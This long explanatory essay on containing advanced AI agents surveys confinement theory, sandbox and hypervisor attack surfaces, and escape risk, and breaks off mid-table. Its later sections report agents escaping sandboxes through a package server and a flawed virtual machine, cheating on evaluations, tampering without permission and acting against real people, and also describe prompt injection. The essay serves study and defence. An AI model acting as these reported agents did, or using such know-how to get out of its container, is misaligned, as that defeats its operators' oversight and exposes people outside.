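# Why an advanced AI system may be harder to contain than ordinary software, and what proving a container secure would require

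## What does it mean to contain an AI system, and where does the demand for proof come from?

Containment, in AI safety, means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect to what its operators have allowed, whatever the system tries to do. Older writing calls this boxing or confinement. It differs from alignment, the attempt to give a system aims that its makers would endorse, and from supervision, in which people or other programs watch a system at work and step in. *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 account by the AI company Anthropic of its own practice, makes the same distinction between training and instructions, which shape what a model tends to do, and containment, which limits what it can do. Anthropic had earlier relied on users to approve each action of its coding agent. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them.

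The container consists of all the software, hardware, network rules and staff procedures that enforce the limits on an AI system. Some researchers think today's containers are probably inadequate for advanced AI. Some also think the standard for a good container should be closer to mathematical proof than to the testing and patching that people accept for ordinary software.

### An agent, a virtual machine and a package server

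Suppose a company wants to test how well an AI agent repairs software. The agent is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, with tools that let it run commands and edit files. The company gives it a simulated computer to work on and blocks its internet access. But programmers constantly download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, and the agent can do little without them. The company therefore leaves one route open, to an internal server that fetches packages from the internet and passes them on.

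OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an arrangement of this kind. The company used it for some of its training and testing until that summer, when its agents got out through the package server. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that this server was the agents' only permitted connection to the network.

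The simulated computer is one kind of sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which people run code they do not trust. Sandboxes differ mainly in what separates the code inside from the real machine, or host. A software container packs a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine, but the program still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls memory, devices and permissions, and a program has to go through it to open a file or send data. Developers commonly run and test agents in software containers, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026).

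A virtual machine (VM) has its own operating system and kernel, running on hardware that the host simulates. The security engineer Artem Dinaburg describes VMs as the generally accepted solution for agents that need the full powers of a computer (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, 2026). The hypervisor is the program that creates VMs and separates them from each other and from the host. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, compares it to an ordinary operating system, except that it separates whole machines instead of programs. Some hypervisors run directly on the hardware, while others run on top of a full host operating system, in which case the separation depends on that system too.

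The attack surface is all the code and interfaces that the contained system can interact with and so might exploit. In the example, this includes the VM's simulated disk and network card as well as the package server. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured part of the attack surface of five products that run AI-written code. They ran the same small job in each and counted the different kinds of request that the sandboxing software made to the host's kernel. The software container made 57 kinds, a product that puts a substitute kernel between the code and the host made 33, and three products built on lightweight virtual machines made 5, 13 and 22. The products ranked differently on how many of 14 kernel features that attackers had abused in the past they left within reach. The substitute kernel left 5, the software container 11, and one of the virtual-machine products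 12. A feature within reach is not necessarily exploitable, but the counts suggest that the type of sandbox alone determines less about the attack surface than one might expect.

The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must all work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. NIST's glossary entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes hardware and firmware as well as software. A part is "trusted" if security depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. The company in the example has to trust the processor, the hypervisor and usually the host's kernel. It also has to trust the package server, because the server can reach the internet and a fault in it may open that connection to the agent.

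Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an article by an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney. At the usual estimate of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, they contain thousands of faults. A fault that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability, and a vulnerability is a zero-day if the people who could fix it do not yet know about it. Even diligent patching offers no protection against a zero-day.

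A claim that a container is secure has to specify a threat model and a security policy. The threat model describes what the attacker can do, knows and wants. The security policy states precisely what must never happen, or which information may flow where. In the example, the policy might be that the agent may request packages from the server and receive them, and that nothing else may pass between the virtual machine and the outside. Even a policy this short needs care, because the names of the packages the agent requests are themselves information leaving the machine.

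Threat models vary. Marchand and colleagues assume a motivated adversarial agent that can type commands inside a software container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume an operator who distrusts the code but trusts the machines it runs on, and they leave out attacks that use unpublished bugs. That is a sensible way to compare products, but a good score in their study is no evidence that a product would contain an agent that can find such bugs.

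Containment is also distinct from protecting a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A weight thief starts outside and tries to get in, while the adversary in containment is already inside. OpenAI lists more isolated sandboxes and tighter control of access to weights as separate measures. The two tasks overlap if an agent copies its own weights to an outside machine, which is a containment failure. But even a perfect container would not stop an employee from selling the weights to someone who could then run the model without a container.

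### Lampson's confinement problem

The containment problem predates any AI system that would need containing. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, posed it in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) for computers that several parties share. A customer runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. Designers already knew fairly well how to stop the service from reading anything the customer had not handed over, but Lampson saw two remaining risks to the customer. The service might do its job badly, and Lampson knew no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program, though wrong output would leave the customer with evidence. The service might also pass the data to the service's owner, usually without leaving any sign.

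Preventing that leak is the confinement problem. Lampson wanted a solution under which "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data". A confined program may stop working, but it must not leak. This is a far stronger demand than that the programs someone has tested don't leak, and it calls for proof because it covers every program.

Lampson's examples of leaks range from the obvious to the obscure. The service can keep the data and return it when the service's owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It can encode data in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. It can also vary its load on the machine so that another program can read the message from the system's speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody designed it to.

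Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. A looser, workable rule is that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. The operating system cannot itself be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers must earn that trust by listing every channel and blocking each one. Lampson argued that this was possible, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

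Under the rule, the company can either confine the package server or trust it. A confined server could not do its job of fetching packages from the internet, so the company has to trust it.

### The problem restated for AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem and rules to AI safety. In *The AI containment problem*, he writes that secure long-term confinement of AI is unlikely to be possible, and that the hope is to gain time for a better solution.

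*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) examines what a container would have to do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The paper treats containment mainly as laboratory equipment, because researchers would have to test systems they had built but did not fully understand, and would need results they could believe.

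Their example is a system that pursues only a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them skip levels, and even set the score to 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, the largest number that fits in its score field. A capable system would look for such bugs too. If the software that reports the score uses a larger field, the system could get a higher score by exploiting the software around the game, and it would have reason to do so even without any hostility to people.

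Babcock and colleagues expected systems with many different goals to take similar intermediate steps: pass the test, gain control of the test environment, make copies on other computers, and look for vulnerabilities that would help. Yet testing is the main way to learn how intelligent a system is and what it aims at. Developers must therefore choose a container before they know what it has to withstand, and a test of whether testing is safe may itself be unsafe. The authors concluded that a container should hold even against a system much more intelligent than its developers expect. They set six requirements:

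- It blocks every input and output channel that developers did not intend. That covers the internet, but also radio interference, deleted files still on a disk, and anything that persists from one test to the next.
- It protects logs and debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation that is really running.
- It supports tripwires, automatic checks that can halt the system, and the system can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
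- It makes runs reproducible, so that researchers can repeat odd behaviour and examine it.
- It allows a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after a test.
- It keeps simultaneous tests from passing information to each other.

Lampson cared about secrecy, whereas much of this list is about integrity, meaning whether researchers can rely on their measurements and the machines they use to make them. The authors therefore thought it was not enough to air-gap a computer, or disconnect it from every network. This removes channels but leaves the test data and the hardware unprotected. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, but the authors believed that developers could build a container that did, mostly from existing parts.

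Containment depends on both a mechanism and a policy. The container enforces rules about who may communicate with the system, but the developers choose those rules, and a bad choice can make well-built software ineffective. In role-playing experiments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to let it out, even though they stood to gain money by refusing.

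A year later, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) reported encouraging progress on this human side, where Yampolskiy had proposed ways to limit what a system can say to its operators. On the cybersecurity side, they wrote that "essentially no work has been done" on stopping a system from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet, though they expected existing computer security tools to reduce the risk substantially.

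That remark is now out of date. In 2025 James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor design for powerful AI models. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), the Harvard institute that Mickens directs, compares Guillotine's fail-safes to the containment structures of nuclear power plants. Marchand and colleagues built a public test of how well language models break out of software containers. Still, Andronchik and Lokhmakov, drawing on a 2026 survey of the field, treat containment as an open challenge.

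### Light, medium and heavy containment

In 2016, Babcock and his co-authors wanted different containers for different systems, and they graded containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the developers' work or the system, and heavy containment severely hinders one or the other.

The 2017 guidelines redefined the top grade, heavy containment, as containment that "we have strong theoretical reason to believe is immune to circumvention". In slides for the talk *The AGI Containment Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Babcock writes more bluntly that heavy containment is for when "nothing but a provable guarantee of security will do".

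The examples in the guidelines do not distinguish between how much a measure costs and how certain it is to work. One is to limit the system's output to a few yes/no answers in shuffled order. Another is to run the whole AI as a homomorphically encrypted computation, in which the machine works on encrypted data and the intermediate steps are unreadable without a key kept elsewhere. A third is to put the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, which is expensive, but there is no theorem showing that a remote location is secure.

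On this scale, virtual machines, firewalls and ordinary sandboxes all count as light containment, as does the agent's setup with its VM and package server. The authors thought light containment was unlikely to be enough for a superintelligent system, meaning one well beyond human ability. The agents of 2026 were not superintelligent. The authors also foresaw that developers might use only light or medium containment, because in a competitive field whoever adopts heavy containment falls behind.

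### Three separate claims

The case for a higher standard combines three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

Babcock and colleagues argued in 2017 that present measures are inadequate for advanced AI, based on public records of software flaws. Every major virtualization and sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years, and new ones kept appearing at a rate that suggested many more. In 2026 Dinaburg reached a similar conclusion by experiment, after an OpenAI model escaped from the kind of virtual machine he normally uses as a sandbox. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) wrote of the idea in the title, "It won't work", but he endorses Dinaburg's result without adding a second test. Their claim is about the products and practices of a particular time. If the problem is slow updates or careless configuration,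 better conventional engineering would fix it.

Containing an advanced AI is harder than containing ordinary software. The 2016 paper grants that it is a special case of running untrusted code, and that the closest well-studied problem is containing malware, but argues that the requirements differ enough that every existing mechanism falls somewhat short. The 2017 guidelines note, as a practical example, that AI systems need clusters of machines and graphics processors, and that the drivers for those processors have both a complicated attack surface and low-level access to the hardware. Advanced AI could be harder to contain than ordinary software even if current containers were holding well against current models.

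The standard for containing an advanced AI system should be proof that the container is secure, or something close to it. Here, proof means formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated specification. Much of the early work on containment assumed a superintelligent adversary, which must be treated as able to use any exploit that is possible in theory. A record of failed attacks by people is therefore weak evidence of security. Testing and patching also depend on learning from failures, and Babcock and colleagues feared that an escape might allow no second chance. They wrote that perfect security against such an adversary may be impossible, but that it is important to get very close.

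They did not ask for proof in every case, however. Their prototype would layer dissimilar existing tools, any of which might have bugs, with alarms between the layers to catch an intruder. Confidence in it would come from years of review by independent experts. Someone can accept that today's containers fail and that AI makes the problem harder, and still think that a design like this is enough for every system short of a superintelligence.

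## Why might an AI be harder to contain than ordinary software?

Ordinary computer systems contain many bugs, yet most people who use them come to little harm. By Heiser's rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, an operating system of 20 million lines has 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. Programmers may write better code than they did 20 years ago, but even a tenfold improvement would leave 2,000 to 6,000. Only some bugs are vulnerabilities, and an attacker can reach only some of those. Heiser finds about ten critical exploits a year for Linux, which many servers run, in the public list kept by the US organisation MITRE.

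People can tolerate these numbers largely because attackers face limits. Whether an AI is harder to contain than ordinary software depends on how many of those limits also apply to it.

### Why faulty systems are usually safe enough

Decades after posing the confinement problem, Lampson asked in *Computer Security in the Real World* why nearly all computers were so easy to attack and why this seemed to matter so little. About half a billion people were then online. A determined and competent attacker could steal or destroy the data on almost any connected computer, but the actual damage was modest.

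Lampson's answer starts with houses and shops, which are not very secure either. A burglar weighs the likely gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Locks only have to make a break-in troublesome enough to deter casual intruders. Owners accept a risk when the expected loss is less than the cost of better protection. Near-perfect defences such as safe-deposit boxes exist, but people use them only for valuables they seldom need.

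A system with thousands of bugs can still have many happy users, because ordinary use reaches very few of its possible states. Attackers try to force it into the others, so the danger depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try.

Most attackers need to make money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft Research report, points out that an attacker who targets the public in bulk needs a method that pays on average. An attacker who knows the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. Many insecure habits persist because nobody can exploit them at a profit.

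Figures on exploited flaws are consistent with this. *Why hackers ignore most security flaws* (Axios, 2019) reported a study led by Jay Jacobs, which found that attackers had used only 5.5% of the vulnerabilities researchers had discovered. Google's threat researchers counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, after four years in which the yearly total stayed between 60 and 100 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). They attributed only nine of the 90 to groups that were probably or certainly after money. These figures include only detected attacks, so the true numbers are higher.

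AI has since sped up the discovery of flaws much more than their exploitation. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed per month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported for the news site The Record. Over those eight months, Google saw attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities, including some that already had patches. That was more than the 127 in all of 2025, but well under 1% of those disclosed over the same eight months.

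When an attack on ordinary software succeeds, the victim can usually recover. Somebody notices, the vendor issues a patch, and backups restore what was lost. Lampson thought that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers mattered more than prevention. He made an exception for national security, where avoiding mistakes matters more because the stakes are much higher and no police or courts can punish the attacker. People who want a stricter standard for containing advanced AI are in effect arguing that it should be treated like national security.

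### The agent starts inside the boundary

Lampson lists five ways to defend a computer: isolate it from everyone, exclude the attackers, let them in but restrict what they can do, repair the damage, or punish them. Firewalls work by exclusion. An operator who puts an agent in a sandbox has already let it in, so has to rely on restriction. Lampson considered this hard to get right because every program that the sandboxed code can reach must treat whatever it receives as untrusted.

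Protective software that runs alongside the agent is of little use. In the experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), agents tried to spread from one virtual machine to another, and several times an agent rewrote its own code after an attempt failed. The experimenters had assumed that the agent controlled everything inside its virtual machine, so they put all the enforcement outside, on the host and in supporting services. A filter on what a model may say can block one harmful step, but *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that it does not contain an agent that already has a place to run code.

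An insider can also study its surroundings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

An AI agent starts inside its container, unlike an attacker who has to break in over a network. Malicious programs can also start inside. Analysts run malware in sandboxes to see what it does, and browsers run code from every website a user visits. But a malicious program usually follows a plan its author wrote in advance, while an agent can read an error message and try something else.

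### It needs tools and connections

A malware analyst can often cut a sample off from the network because the analyst only wants to observe its behaviour. An AI agent is harder to isolate because its operator wants it to do a job. Isolation is the most secure of Lampson's five strategies, but it is impractical for most purposes because it also prevents people from using or providing services.

Each tool also adds to the attack surface. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to and from AI agents, argues that autonomy and persistence enlarge the attack surface and that access to tools magnifies the possible misuse.

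However, operators have some choice about how much to connect. In the worm experiments, a server simulated internet access for downloading packages but supplied only content that the researchers had stored beforehand. The company in the earlier example could similarly fill its package server with approved packages and then disconnect it from the internet. The agent could no longer get packages that nobody had foreseen it would need, which would spoil some tests but leave many unaffected. The server would still be part of the attack surface, but breaking into it would no longer give the agent internet access.

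This solution is not available for an agent that answers email or manages a customer's cloud account. The need for connections therefore makes commercial agents much harder to contain than models in a laboratory, where developers can plan most of what a test requires.

### It can find flaws nobody knew about

Finding a new vulnerability in a mature system used to take scarce and expensive experts. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI had a forthcoming model look for them in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published that November, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describe the work. Agents first picked security-relevant parts of the kernel that a user with few privileges could reach. They identified 2,308 possible flaws, tried to reproduce each in a sandbox, and succeeded with 1,724 within 30 hours.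 They then tested which ones an attacker could use. They produced working exploits for 948, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine, and demonstrated information leaks for another 291.

The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices, or about $1,280 for each exploit that gave full control. In June the company had reported 24 such exploits from an earlier model.

The 948 flaws that OpenAI's agents found are in a different category from Heiser's ten critical exploits a year. They are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. An agent in a software container meets that condition because it runs on the host's kernel, although the container may block its access to the part of the kernel with the flaw. The flaws mainly threaten software containers, because in a virtual machine the same flaw would give the agent control of only the simulated computer, and it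 would still have to defeat the hypervisor.

*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Anthropic's coding agent found a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since before 2005. Linux is among the most closely studied programs in the world, so surviving years of human scrutiny is weaker evidence of security than it might appear.

An agent trying to escape would have a harder time than OpenAI's pipeline did. The pipeline had a budget of over a million dollars, machines for testing ideas, and no need to hide. A contained agent may have only the resources provided for its assigned task, and repeated failures may show up in the logs. But the source code of Linux and much other infrastructure is public, and the agent needs only one usable flaw, while the pipeline looked for as many as it could find.

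### Its skill is unknown when developers design the container

Developers have to choose a container before they know what it must withstand, as Babcock and colleagues noted, and they may then keep it for years. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did significantly better than the new trend. Over two years, the length would grow eightfold at the first rate and roughly 34-fold at the second. AISI cautions that the curve describes past results and is not a forecast, but the revision alone would have forced a change of plans for anyone who had designed a container around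 the first estimate.

Some skills appear much more suddenly. Anthropic had its model Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the company repeated the experiment. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

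Even a careful test shows only what an agent can do with a particular amount of computation. AISI found that agents can solve harder tasks when a test allows them more computation. A model that could not escape a container during a short evaluation may therefore escape during a longer job.

Designers of ordinary systems also face improving attackers, but they usually learn of a new technique after it has been used on somebody else, so they can prepare. The developers of a new AI model are the first people to face its skills. The problem is much smaller for a model that has been public for a year, because many other people have tested it.

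### A small chance, repeated

Human attackers get tired and want to be paid, but an AI agent can keep trying for as long as its operator lets it run, at the operator's expense. The operator may also run thousands of copies, since companies test models and customers use them this way.

If an agent has a chance *p* of escaping in a single run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it stays inside in all of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one escape is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one escape over 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

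| Chance of escape per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk at 1% over 1,000 runs, the developers would need a container that fails about once in 100,000 runs. For a million runs, they would need one that fails about once in 100 million.

The formula assumes that *p* is the same in every run and that the runs are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the copies are nearly identical and face the same container. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the container has no flaw the agent can reach, and a 1% chance that it has one the agent finds in a tenth of its runs. The average chance of escape per run is again 0.1%, but the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is only about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that no run can succeed.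 If the container does have such a flaw, about 100 of the 1,000 runs end in an escape.

The 63% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real container. If the main uncertainty is whether a usable flaw exists, repetition adds less risk than the formula suggests, and failure is more likely to involve many copies at once. The formula can also understate the risk, because agents that leave notes for later runs or communicate with each other can build on earlier attempts, so *p* rises with *n*. A developer who detects an attempt and repairs the flaw lowers *p*.

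### Punishment and second chances

The threat of prison does not restrain an AI agent. Courts can punish the company that runs it, which gives the company a reason to build a good container but does not affect what the agent attempts inside it. Developers can penalise escape attempts during training, which may make a model less inclined to try, but they can penalise only the attempts they notice. Any good behaviour that results from this training is also due to alignment rather than containment.

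This difference is smaller than it appears because the most capable human attackers are also hard to deter. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to commercial surveillance vendors and to state-sponsored spies than to criminals after money. Defenders of military and diplomatic networks have long had to assume that attackers are patient and beyond the reach of the courts, and defending against them has not been easy.

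Ordinary security also relies on recovering from breaches, which may not be possible after an advanced AI escapes. Babcock and colleagues feared in 2017 that there might be no second chance. That would be true if the system could copy itself to machines its developers did not control and keep itself running there. Marchand and colleagues cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that treats breaking into computing infrastructure as a precondition for this kind of independent replication. The agent would also need its own weights, suitable hardware, and a way to stop people from switching that hardware off. A developer can still shut down an agent that has left its sandbox but is running on the developer's machines.

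Some lesser harms are just as permanent. Lampson notes that recovery helps with damaged data and interrupted services but not with lost secrecy. Once a password has leaked or a file of medical records has been stolen, nobody can make it secret again. The harm an escaping agent can do therefore depends heavily on what it can reach, and developers can reduce that harm by keeping secrets off the machines where agents run.

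### Cloud companies already run strangers' code

One might expect existing isolation systems to contain an AI agent, since they already contain code from hostile strangers. Cloud companies rent virtual machines to almost anyone with a credit card, including criminals, who can run whatever they like alongside the machines of banks and hospitals. Browsers run code from untrusted websites on an even larger scale.

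Evidence from browsers gives this argument some support. Fewer than 10% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025 were in browsers, down markedly from 2021 and 2022. They take this as a sign that browser hardening is working, though they add that attackers may also have become better at hiding. Each browser escape they examined from that year exploited a weakness in the underlying operating system or hardware, which are also part of the trusted computing base, rather than a general flaw in the browser's own sandbox.

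The comparison with cloud computing is weak partly because cloud companies benefit from all the limits on human attackers described above. A method of escaping a major hypervisor is valuable, and a criminal who uses it risks arrest and may lose it to a patch, so most of the strangers using these machines never try. The good record of cloud companies therefore shows only that their machines hold up against the attacks people have found worth making.

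Cloud companies also enforce a different security policy. They protect the host and the other customers, but they give each customer internet access because the customer pays for it. *SideKernel* (2026), a design for running coding agents in small virtual machines on Apple computers, distinguishes between a south boundary, meant to protect the host from the agent, and a north boundary, meant to prevent the agent from sending data out or attacking other machines. Experience with cloud computing is mostly evidence about the south boundary, but OpenAI's agents got out through a package server, on the north side.

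### Agents are not adversaries

Some sandbox builders argued in April 2026 that an AI agent is not an adversary. Its makers trained it to be helpful, nobody is paying it to attack, and it has no grudge and usually no reason to escape. On this view, the realistic dangers are that the agent makes a mistake, such as deleting the wrong files, or runs harmful code from somebody else, and a fairly light sandbox can deal with both.

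The inconvenience of heavier measures strengthens the case for light sandboxes. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a lightweight sandbox for code that agents run on programmers' own machines. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, a company in this field. They point out that software containers and small virtual machines take time to start, need extra privileges and require someone to maintain the disk images. Lampson observed long ago that people resist security measures that get in their way, so a light sandbox that programmers leave switched on may well protect them better than a heavy one that they avoid.

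*SideKernel*, by contrast, uses a threat model that treats the agent as the adversary, with full control of everything inside the sandbox, regardless of why it might turn hostile. Some of the possible reasons don't require any ill will on the agent's part. One is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Chhabra and colleagues report a study in which 94.4% of the leading agents tested were vulnerable to it. While a helpful agent is following an attacker's instructions, it is as dangerous as an agent with hostile aims.

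An agent may also break out because doing so helps with its task, like the imagined player of Super Mario Brothers that attacks the scoring software. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It also reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that other people rely on, and did so more often than the company's earlier models. In a routine test at AISI, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

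An agent that means no harm will probably make fewer escape attempts and hide them less, so it is less likely to escape in any given run and monitors are more likely to notice its attempts. That may be enough for a programmer running a well-tested agent on files that have a backup. But a container that works only if the agent is not an adversary relies partly on alignment, so its operator needs separate evidence that the agent is well aligned.

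### The defender owns the machine

Developers containing an AI own the hardware it runs on, while defenders in ordinary security have no access to the attacker's computer. The developers can pause the AI, read what it wrote, wipe its memory, and run the same situation again with one detail changed. These powers are probably the best reason to think that containing an AI could be easier in some respects than keeping out human attackers.

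Resetting the machines after each run removes any foothold the agent has gained and any notes it has left, as long as the reset reaches every place where something could persist. This prevents the agent's progress from building up across runs and raising *p*. A reset cannot bring back anything that has already left the container.

Pausing works only if someone notices in time. OpenAI's pipeline, with many agents working in parallel, produced an average of one exploit giving full control every two minutes over its 30 hours. Someone reading the logs the next morning would be far too late, so the pause has to be automatic, and the alarm that triggers it becomes part of the container. Inspection also requires records that the agent cannot alter. The worm experimenters also ran one program that checked the containment rules and another that restored any that had changed.

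Developers can also limit an agent's time, computation and tools. At about $1,280 per exploit, an agent with a budget of $50 is unlikely to find a new way to take over a Linux machine. But that figure is an average from a bulk search. And if a thousand such agents can share their work, they have $50,000 between them, enough for about 39 exploits at that price. The cost will probably fall as models improve. A tight budget also makes the agent less useful, and if developers apply it only during testing, they will underestimate what the model can do later with a larger one.

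### Using AI to fix the flaws first

OpenAI's agents also wrote patches for the flaws they found, and security researchers reviewed the exploits and patches before reporting them to the Linux maintainers. OpenAI writes that the maintainers are moving quickly. Defenders might reduce the thousands of faults in Heiser's estimate to very few that an agent can use, if they can search with the best models before anyone else has them and spend more on the search than an attacker could.

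Finding software flaws is now easier than checking and fixing them. In the first week of a joint project with OpenAI, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used AI models to find hundreds of bugs in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed reports across 19 projects. It also describes how maintainers who were already stretched had to separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users". The researcher who discovered the 23-year-old flaw had not reported several hundred other possible bugs because he had not yet had time to check them.

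Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what was wrong. Google's researchers told Greig that AI may be making this comparison easier, and that the rise in exploitation in 2026 came from the rapid use of high-risk flaws rather than a surge in zero-days. A container's developer is better placed to defend against this than the general public because it controls a limited number of machines, can install a patch on the day it appears, and can remove software the agent does not need.

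In the long run, this may favour defenders. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects that programmers will eventually build such searches into how they write software, and that code will then be harder to exploit than ever. But deSouza warns that the transition is a critical period of risk.

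A container for a new frontier model falls within that window as long as each generation of models finds flaws that the last one missed. OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Developers who hardened a container with their previous model may therefore have left flaws that the new one can find. They could have the new model search the container too, but they would have to run it somewhere while it searched and trust it to report everything it found.

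## Have present containment measures held?

When Babcock and colleagues judged containers inadequate in 2017, their only evidence was public records of software flaws. Better evidence appeared in 2026. Researchers ran controlled tests in which they told a model to break out of its container and watched whether it could. There was also a series of incidents in which agents working on other tasks reached systems their operators thought were closed to them. These incidents show which parts of real containers failed, although most of the accounts come from the organisations responsible.

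### Software containers with known weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, tests whether a model can escape a flawed software container. Marchand and colleagues placed each container inside a virtual machine and put a file on the virtual machine's disk, where nothing in the container should be able to read it. A model succeeds only if it submits the file's exact contents. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known vulnerabilities, so an escape does not endanger the researchers' systems.

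The researchers deliberately put a weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Four are in the orchestration software that manages large numbers of containers, eight in the runtime that sets up each one, and six in the kernel underneath. Some are settings that give the container far too much access, and others are published flaws in old versions of the software. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, which is under half an hour for levels 1 and 2. The agents knew they had to get out of a container but not which weakness to look for, and nobody was monitoring for intruders.

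Each model made five attempts at each task. OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models escaped less often, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18% of runs and the open-source GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The newer GPT-5.2 escaped in 27%. In 92% of its failures it stopped trying before its budget ran out, so its score partly reflects a tendency to stop early and not just its ability to escape. Many runs cost about a dollar each.

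These results were out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues then tested newer models with 40 times the budget. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed runs, the agent had crashed its own sandbox. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would stop the agent and attract attention. The larger budget probably explains part of the improvement, since the earlier models also did better with larger budgets.

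Every task contains a hole, so the scores don't measure how often real software containers have one. The test also leaves out zero-days and escapes from hypervisors, and it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models because one model has solved every task. It does show that an operator cannot count on a known weakness going unnoticed. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker, a widely used product for running software containers, as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum.

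### An ordinary virtual machine and a minimal one

In August 2026, Dinaburg, at Trail of Bits, tested the hypervisor. He gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model then in preview, a common kind of virtual machine on a Linux computer, the host. The virtual machine ran on QEMU, a program that simulates a computer's devices, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that acts as a hypervisor. Together, these are meant to prevent code inside the virtual machine from reading or changing anything on the host. The agent's task was to read a file on the host. Each time it escaped the virtual machine, Dinaburg updated the host and let it try again. He then tested it against Firecracker, a hypervisor whose developers kept the attack surface as small as they could.

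| State of the host | What the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12, an older version of Linux, without the latest kernel update | A kernel flaw made public a few weeks earlier | The host froze |
| Latest Debian 12 kernel | Two flaws in a networking library, which its developers had fixed but Debian 12 still contained | Escape |
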